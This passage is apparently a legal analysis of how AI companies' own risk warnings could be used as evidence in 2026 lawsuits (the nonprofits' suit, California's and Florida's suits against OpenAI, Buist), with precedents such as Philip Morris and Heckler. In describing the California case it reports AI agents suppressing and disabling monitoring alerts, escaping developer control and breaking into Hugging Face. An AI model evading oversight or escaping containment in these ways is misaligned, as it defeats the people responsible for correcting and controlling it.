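Amodei's testimony is also protected because he gave it to a legislature. Section 47 of California's Civil Code, reproduced by Casemine, makes statements in a legislative, judicial or other official proceeding "privileged". The privilege began as a defense to defamation, but courts have extended it to many other kinds of suit. A summary by the law firm Severson describes a 2018 case in which the privilege protected people who had tried to persuade a government body to act.

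The nonprofits therefore could not sue Anthropic for any harm that Amodei's testimony itself caused. If a biotechnology company lost investors because his testimony frightened the senators, the privilege would probably defeat its claim too. But the privilege does not by itself make the testimony unusable as evidence.

The leading case on this point is the Supreme Court of California's *Oren Royal Oaks Venture v. Greenberg, Bernhard, Weiss & Karma, Inc.* (1986). A developer planned to build 50 homes in Encino, and a neighbor, Ronald Stanman, challenged the project under environmental law. The developer then sued Stanman and his lawyers for abuse of process, alleging that Stanman had offered to drop his challenge in return for money or a plot of land. It wanted to use the settlement talks as evidence of his motive.

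The court let the developer use the talks as evidence of motive, though the developer lost for other reasons. It treated section 47 as a limit on liability, unlike attorney-client privilege, which keeps evidence out of court. The decision concerned statements connected with a lawsuit. The same reasoning should apply to legislative testimony because the same part of section 47 covers it, but Anthropic's lawyers could argue that such testimony deserves stronger protection.

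That argument has some appeal because Congress depends on witnesses who know more than its members do. In 2023, few people outside the AI companies could have told senators how much a model helped with the difficult steps of making a weapon. If Anthropic's lawyers had expected the testimony to appear in a complaint, they might have advised Amodei to submit a short, cautious statement and decline questions. But the law already makes a similar compromise for people who lobby the government. They are generally immune from liability for lobbying, though the US Supreme Court noted in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a judge may still admit evidence of the lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct.

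### Whether the companies would say less

A company that speaks frankly about danger gives its opponents more to quote. In this lawsuit, Amodei's frankness has left Anthropic more exposed than Google or Meta. A lawyer advising a sixth AI company could easily conclude that its chief executive should talk about curing cancer instead of AI's dangers.

Research on other industries suggests the worry is reasonable. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of companies whose products had killed someone. Participants gave a company little credit for carefully weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it, and the analysis could even make them want to punish the company more. The effect should be smaller in this case, since a judge would decide it and the nonprofits want no damages.

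Silence would give a company only limited protection, because the plaintiffs could still rely on what was common knowledge in its industry, as in *ConAgra*, and demand its internal documents in discovery.

For that reason, the most damaging response would probably happen inside the companies. The public would lose little if executives stopped comparing AI to demons, but a good deal more if a company told its researchers not to estimate the probability of disaster in writing, or kept them from publishing papers like Google DeepMind's. Such estimates and papers would also help a company discover that its next model was too dangerous to release.

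JB Branch of Public Citizen has, in effect, answered this objection. When the companies warned in 2026 about AI-enabled cyberattacks, Branch argued that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also needs "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability", as Common Dreams reported. Warnings are worth protecting largely because people can act on them, so a rule that stopped a court from acting on them would defeat part of the purpose. But Branch's argument is about whether companies should face rules, and it doesn't show that they would keep warning if each warning made a court-ordered shutdown more likely.

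### What the companies must disclose anyway

California law prevents the companies from going entirely quiet about catastrophic risk. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include help with biological weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control.

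SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. This matters for the discouragement argument because, if Anthropic's leaders privately believed that a new model posed a serious risk of mass casualties, they could not lawfully tell the public it was safe to protect the company from lawsuits. They could still say less, because SB 53 does not require chief executives to estimate the odds of a civilizational catastrophe.

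The law has other gaps. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition covers loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. An escape like the one in July, which injured nobody, might have to qualify on another ground, such as a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

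New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 1, 2027, requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Employees may also warn of dangers if their company does not. SB 53 protects certain workers who report catastrophic dangers, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections for frontier models in May 2026.

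Courts may strike down or narrow some disclosure laws. xAI, the predecessor of SpaceX's AI division, is using the First Amendment to challenge another California law, on the disclosure of training data. It failed to get a preliminary injunction and appealed. The Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, warned that a win for xAI would make AI much harder to govern because companies could hide basic facts about their products. If the courts agreed with xAI, voluntary warnings would become more valuable, and the argument for protecting them would become stronger.

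Securities law pushes companies toward disclosure more strongly than either state's AI law. Investors can sue over a risk that Anthropic left out of its S-1, but they have trouble claiming they weren't warned about a risk it disclosed. The sentence about insurance can therefore help the nonprofits while protecting Anthropic from its shareholders. Because Anthropic hopes to raise tens of billions of dollars, shareholder suits are probably a greater financial risk to it than the nonprofits' lawsuit.

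A company must also update its warnings to reflect what has already happened. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent company for describing a security problem as a possibility when, they alleged, it had already happened. A developer whose agents have broken into other organizations' computers would risk a similar lawsuit if it told investors only that its agents *might* do so.

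### Repairs and training pauses

California law already accepts that evidence rules can discourage good behavior. Suppose a customer slips on a shop's staircase and the owner installs a handrail the next day. If the customer could use the handrail to prove that the staircase had been unsafe, the owner might wait until the lawsuit was over to install it. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code therefore bars using later "remedial or precautionary measures" to prove negligence or culpable conduct. The rule covers only measures taken after an event, and only if taking them earlier would have made the event less likely.

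OpenAI's training pause in September could qualify, at least for the incidents before it. A model that is not training or running cannot escape, so an earlier pause would have made an escape less likely. OpenAI would have a good objection if the nonprofits argued that the pause proved it was at fault for those incidents.

But section 1151 would not obviously prevent the nonprofits from using the pause to show that OpenAI could survive a halt. The section also deals with fault for a past event, while the nonprofits are trying to prevent future harm. And if OpenAI presented the pause as proof of its own caution, it would struggle to stop the nonprofits from discussing it too.

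Section 1151 also may not apply to this kind of claim. In *Ault v. International Harvester Company* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, where the plaintiff need not prove negligence. The court found it unrealistic to think that a mass producer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial. The UCL does not generally require proof of fault either, so the nonprofits could cite *Ault*. OpenAI would answer that the nonprofits have borrowed a form of public nuisance that requires knowledge, which closely resembles section 1151's "culpable conduct".

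The reasoning in *Ault* also bears on warnings. A company that believes its technology might kill millions has reasons to discuss the danger that far outweigh the risk of an awkward quotation in court. This argument is persuasive for large, visible dangers, but less so for a tentative internal estimate that a researcher could leave unwritten with almost no consequences.

### A shield for warnings

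Section 1151 would not protect the ten warnings themselves. A prediction about AI is not a repair, and several of the executives spoke years before the incidents of 2026. Other laws do protect candor, but in fairly narrow circumstances:

| Law | What it protects | Would it cover the AI warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Code section 1160 | Expressions of sympathy to an accident victim or the victim's family, though not admissions of fault | No |
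| Evidence Code section 1157 | Records of hospital committees that review the quality of care | No, but legislators could copy it for internal safety reviews |
| Federal law on transport accidents | Official accident reports, in suits for damages | No |
| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) | Companies' written statements about the "Y2K" computer bug | No, but it is the closest model |

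Congress passed the Y2K law because companies were reluctant to tell one another which of their computers might fail when the date changed to 2000. In most private lawsuits, the law barred the other side from using a company's readiness disclosure to prove that what it said was true. The law made exceptions, including one for bad faith and fraud, and did not protect companies from regulators.

A copy of that law for AI would not change the nonprofits' case much. They could no longer offer Amodei's 25% as evidence that the danger is real, but it is already weak evidence of that. Unless legislators went further than Congress did in 1998, the nonprofits could still offer the warning as proof of what Anthropic knew, which is its most helpful use to them.

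The best-known safe-harbor proposal in AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), aims to protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith from being suspended or sued by AI companies. It does not propose protecting the companies' own statements.

Medicine offers better evidence of what a shield might do, because many American states have passed laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court. Supporters hoped the laws would make doctors more open and patients less angry. But McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) that the laws did not reduce malpractice claims, and that they made lawsuits more likely for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery. This may be because a patient who hears an apology learns that something went wrong and can then look for other evidence. A lawyer could likewise learn from an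 AI executive's warning which documents to request, even if the warning itself is inadmissible.

The University of Michigan's hospitals had more success with a policy of admitting mistakes and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) reported that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. The hospitals also acted on the mistakes they admitted, whereas the nonprofits mainly accuse AI companies of describing a danger and then carrying on.

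A San Francisco judge could not create a rule excluding the companies' warnings, because section 351 of the Evidence Code makes relevant evidence admissible unless a statute provides otherwise. If legislators wanted such a rule, the strongest case would be for protecting detailed risk assessments that a company gives to a regulator, since those are expensive to produce, easy to stop writing and useful to a regulator with the power to respond. The case for protecting a chief executive's prediction at a conference is much weaker, because a company could then announce a danger in public, take credit for its honesty, and object when the people it had warned cited the warning in court.

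## How other lawsuits have used a defendant's own warnings

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a similar case in the same court. Like the nonprofits, he sued under the Unfair Competition Law and alleges a public nuisance. But he sued only OpenAI, and he uses the company's warnings to prove something much narrower than a danger to humanity.

### California's case against OpenAI

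California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade" while repeatedly assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards, including close monitoring and secure test environments.

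The warnings help the state argue that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", as its lawyers put it, because OpenAI had predicted AI-powered cyberattacks for years. They also make the company's assurances more misleading, if the assurances were false, because people have more reason to rely on a company's claim that a danger is under control when it has also told them the danger is serious. The state alleges that OpenAI in fact left out or removed protections during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped.

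Bonta needs to prove that OpenAI knew about a kind of attack that then happened, not that AI might kill everyone. His case matches warning to harm much more closely than anything in the nonprofits' opening does.

His office's lawyers complain that OpenAI's own statements about the attack have evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. They say the company simply chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. This is a shrewd point, because saying that a machine "went rogue" suggests that nobody was to blame. The nonprofits rely on the frightening picture of rogue AI, and OpenAI could try to use it as an excuse, though the nonprofits would answer that a company should not build what it cannot control.

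The state quotes one warning of catastrophe, from current and former OpenAI employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". California's narrow rule on employees' statements would make the warning difficult to admit as OpenAI's own, especially where it came from people who had already left.

A judge would probably learn more from OpenAI's technical disclosures than from Altman's remarks in 2015. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state relies on two of them. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The California Attorney General's office adds that OpenAI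 admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The nonprofits could use all of this against OpenAI too.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state had singled the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The nonprofits could quote this reply, because a spokesperson has authority to speak for his company and Pusateri said the problem exists throughout the industry. But the statement would count as proof that the problem is real only against OpenAI.

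Boone reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that he is seeking restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of these reported requests is for a freeze. As attorney general, Bonta also does not have to show lost money or a special injury, two requirements that are problems for the nonprofits.

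His suit could make the nonprofits' case against OpenAI harder. If OpenAI argues that the nonprofits don't qualify for the public-interest exemption from the anti-SLAPP law, it can now point to a public case about the same attack in the same court. But a finding that the attack was a public nuisance would give the nonprofits a precedent, though one trial judge's decision would not bind another.

The state's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is all an attorney general received, four nonprofits probably won't get candid internal estimates of catastrophic risk quickly through discovery.

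### Florida and the eight states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It also sued Altman personally.

The Florida Attorney General's office, in its *Complaint* (2026), uses several of the statements that the nonprofits later quoted. It cites Altman's prediction about the end of the world and calls his attitude "cavalier" but "no joke". It also quotes his February 2015 blog post, where he described a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, a passage the nonprofits left out of their opening. It also cites his 2023 remarks about AI that could design pathogens or hack into computer systems.

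Like the nonprofits, Florida wrongly presents Altman's survival supplies as a precaution against AI alone. It uses the supplies to argue that he planned for his own safety and neglected everyone else's, but that argument is weaker if he was mainly worried about a virus.

Because Florida is suing Altman himself, it can use his own 2015 statements against him without showing that he spoke for a company that did not yet exist, an obstacle the nonprofits face. Florida's evidence code also resembles the broader federal rule on employees' statements, so it could cover an email from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. In it, he told the board that the company was putting product and revenue first and safety third. Florida's lawyers take the email from a magazine article, so they would still need the email itself or a witness.

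The warnings are mainly evidence of willfulness. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that the court required in *ConAgra*. Florida also accuses OpenAI of negligence, which requires the state to show that the harm was foreseeable.

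But Altman was mostly warning about a different harm. Florida's lawyers blame ChatGPT for dangerous medical advice, suicides and shootings. Predicting that a superhuman machine might exterminate humanity is not the same as foreseeing that a chatbot would tell a teenager that two drugs were safe to mix. Florida has a better quotation in the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes", which is roughly what Florida says happened.

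Florida uses an extinction warning most effectively when it compares what OpenAI promised with what it delivered. According to the complaint, Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to the superalignment team, to work on a problem that could lead to "human extinction", but the team received 1% or 2%, much of it on the oldest hardware. If that is true, the likelihood of extinction hardly matters, because the company described a grave danger and then delivered a small fraction of the effort it had promised against it.

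Tuoi Tre News reported that Florida's September motion to bar new models without outside oversight was still pending on November 13. OpenAI had already ended its training pause by then, so the judge cannot treat the pause as a substitute for an order. Florida's motion is harder to support because its evidence concerns what an existing chatbot told its users, while the order would restrain systems that nobody has used yet. This gap between evidence and remedy is wider in the nonprofits' case.

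The eight states that sued in October also base their case on harm to users. According to Boone, they claim that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Predictions of catastrophe add little to such claims, because the states can present the conversations and injuries as evidence.

The warnings would matter more to the states' request for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If OpenAI's own researchers have written that nobody yet knows how to ensure alignment, the states could cite those statements to argue that the company can't meet this condition now. The order would then work much like a freeze on this kind of research.

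### When slowing down is the alleged wrong

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, calls the case *Buist v. Anthropic*.

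The subscribers argue that an agreement among rivals to "pace the frontier", a phrase Law360 quotes, is similar to an agreement to raise prices, because customers get less for the same money. The plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

They object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation. The concession on lobbying is prudent, because lobbying is generally immune from antitrust liability.

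In *Buist*, the public statements of September 12 are themselves all or most of the alleged agreement, whereas the nonprofits' case uses Amodei's warnings as evidence about the building of dangerous systems. The *Buist* plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They treat it as an early sign of coordination, but the employees were asking for government help, and the companies can argue that this was lobbying.

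Two quotations look especially awkward for the defendants. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, which suggests he knew antitrust law might be a problem. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption to begin. Neither statement proves an illegal agreement, and four executives can endorse the same idea in public without committing their companies to anything.

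The companies cannot easily defend themselves by saying the danger is real. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. A court may respond similarly to a sincere warning that AI could kill millions.

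One group of plaintiffs is suing the companies for not stopping, and another is suing them for agreeing to slow down. In theory, the companies can avoid both kinds of liability if each slows down independently, or if a court or legislature orders all of them to do so. An injunction imposed over their objections would not be an agreement between competitors, but a joint settlement in which all five promised the nonprofits a freeze would be riskier.

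The September statements could also help the nonprofits more than most of their ten quotations. They are recent, and they come from men who were then leading the businesses concerned. They would give the nonprofits a senior Google figure to quote and a remark Musk made while he controlled an AI company. They also concern the speed of development, which the proposed orders would restrict. Zuckerberg was not among the four executives, and Meta is not a defendant in *Buist*.

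### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk had sued OpenAI himself, accusing Altman and others of betraying the promise to run it as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

The most damaging statements in that trial were private ones about money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read from his diary to the jury. The Florida Attorney General's office quotes an entry in which he asked himself what would "take me to $1B". Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying".

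Human extinction had a much smaller part in the trial. According to press accounts, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what Musk's AI expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could say about threats to humanity's existence after OpenAI's lawyers objected. The limit fits the dispute, because OpenAI could have broken a promise to stay a nonprofit whether AI was harmless or deadly. The jury would have learned little about the promise from testimony about extinction, and it might have frightened them. By the same accounts, Musk lost because he had sued too late.

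The same objection should not keep talk of catastrophe out of the nonprofits' case, because danger is central to their nuisance claim. It might still succeed on particular issues, such as whether OpenAI's agents broke into a database, which a judge can decide without that evidence.

Florida's complaint already uses material from the trial, including the diary and McCauley's testimony. The nonprofits could do the same with anything useful Musk said on the witness stand about the dangers of AI. He controlled an AI company by then and was under oath, so his testimony would be harder to dismiss than his 2014 remark about demons.

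### Private knowledge and public denial

The tobacco cases are the best-known example of lawyers using an industry's own statements as evidence against it. The US government sued the major cigarette makers in 1999 under RICO, a federal racketeering law, accusing them of defrauding smokers for half a century. After a non-jury trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled largely for the government in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2006).

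She could compare the companies' public statements with their private documents. In 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in an internal memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Three decades later, the heads of the largest tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The public denials were fraudulent because the private documents showed that the industry knew they were false.

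The nonprofits have nearly the opposite kind of evidence, since the executives gave their warnings in public. A company that announces a danger and keeps creating it may be reckless, but it hasn't deceived anyone about the danger. Bonta's case, which claims that OpenAI promised safeguards it did not use, is therefore closer to the tobacco precedent than the nonprofits' case.

Discovery could give the plaintiffs evidence like that in the tobacco lawsuits, such as messages in which an AI company's engineers told each other that its test environments were not secure while the company told the public that they were.

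Kessler found that cigarettes caused disease and death on an enormous scale, but she did not order the companies to stop selling them. She barred them from further deception, banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered them to publish corrective statements. An appeals court had already ruled in 2005 that the government could not use RICO to take $280 billion in past profits, because the law allowed only orders that would prevent future violations. The same court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

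She tailored her order to the lying the government had proved. By that logic, proof that the companies let agents escape would support an order about containment and monitoring, not a freeze.

### Two attempts to stop an experiment

Judges have occasionally decided whether scientists may try something new that opponents fear could spread or cause destruction on a vast scale. In two American cases, the opponents relied on the same statute, but one group won for a while and the other lost completely.

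In the early 1980s, researchers at the University of California wanted to spray genetically altered bacteria on a field of potatoes. Ordinary bacteria of that species help frost form on leaves. The researchers had removed the gene responsible, hoping the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and protect the crop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that oversaw such research, approved the test in 1983.

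The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several allies. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions before acting. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court agreed that NIH had not done this properly and upheld an order stopping the test.

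NIH's earlier statements counted against it. The agency had originally prohibited the deliberate release of such organisms. In its environmental study in the 1970s, it had recognized that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not then stop it. Yet when it approved the potato test, it gave almost no attention to whether the bacteria would travel beyond the field. The plaintiffs had to show that the agency had skipped a step the law required, not that the bacteria were dangerous. The agency's earlier warning made the omission hard to excuse.

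The trial judge had also blocked NIH from approving any similar release, but the appeals court struck down that part of the order as too broad. The potato test was delayed until 1987, when the researchers sprayed their field after further review and no disaster followed.

*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) was about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. They sued in Hawaii under the same environmental law and asked the court to stop American participation until the government had studied the risk.

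The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the fear was reasonable. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's construction cost and did not control it, so its role was too small to trigger the law. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because Wagner had no standing. It considered his fear speculative and added that the feared injury, the destruction of the Earth, was "in no way attributable" to the government's failure to write an environmental study.

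Sancho and Wagner also had no warning from the other side to quote. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, had studied its safety and found no danger. Its main argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. AI companies have no comparable natural experiment, and several of their leaders have said the risk is real. The nonprofits therefore have a considerably stronger factual case than the collider's opponents had.

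The companies will still find *Sancho* useful because an order against American agencies would not have stopped a machine in Europe, just as an order against five American groups would not stop developers in China. The comparison is only partial, since each AI company controls its own systems and California courts do not apply the federal rules on standing.

### What the successful plaintiffs had

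The table compares how plaintiffs used the defendants' words and what came of it.

| Case | Words the plaintiffs used | What they wanted to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California against OpenAI (2026) | Warnings about AI cyberattacks, and promises of safeguards | The attack was foreseeable and the promises misleading | Undecided |
| Florida against OpenAI (2026) | Altman's predictions, and OpenAI's technical report | Willful and negligent conduct | Undecided; motion on new models pending in mid-November |
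| *Buist v. Anthropic* (2026) | Public calls to slow down | An illegal agreement | Undecided |
| Musk against OpenAI (2026) | A private diary and other internal evidence | A broken promise to remain a nonprofit | Musk lost because he sued too late |
| *Philip Morris* (2006) | Internal documents and public denials | Fraud | An order against deception, not against sales |
| *Heckler* (1985) | The agency's earlier study of the risk | A legally required step was missing | One experiment halted for a time |
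| *Sancho* (2008) | No warning from the defendants | A duty to study the risk | Dismissed |

A specific statute helps plaintiffs only if it governs whoever controls the activity. Sancho and Wagner lost under the same statute that the Foundation on Economic Trends had used successfully. The Foundation was challenging a potato test that needed NIH's approval, while American agencies had little say over the collider.

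Past harm helps plaintiffs a great deal, as it did in *Philip Morris* and *ConAgra*, but the court in *Heckler* stopped the potato test although it had harmed nobody. The *Heckler* plaintiffs also did not need to show that the defendant's public and private statements conflicted, which was essential to proving fraud in *Philip Morris*. Plaintiffs evidently do not need all three advantages. However, none of these courts stopped a lawful activity mainly because the people doing it had called it dangerous.

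The nonprofits can point to past harm mainly in their claims against OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have not alleged deception. They also lack a statute like the one in *Heckler*, the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies to federal agencies, not private companies.

California's SB 53 might supply part of what is missing. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, and those frameworks must cover risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. If the nonprofits could show that a company had trained or tested a system without taking the steps it had promised in its framework, they could ask for an order stopping that work until the company complied. The order would resemble the one in *Heckler*, and the judge would not have to decide how likely human extinction is. The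 company's warnings would help show why the skipped step mattered.

One objection is that only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. The nonprofits could reply that they want an injunction instead, and are borrowing the statute through the Unfair Competition Law. A judge might still conclude that legislators meant to leave enforcement to the state. Even if the nonprofits won that argument, they would get a temporary and conditional halt, probably against one company at a time, which is far less than capping all five groups at their November 2026 level.
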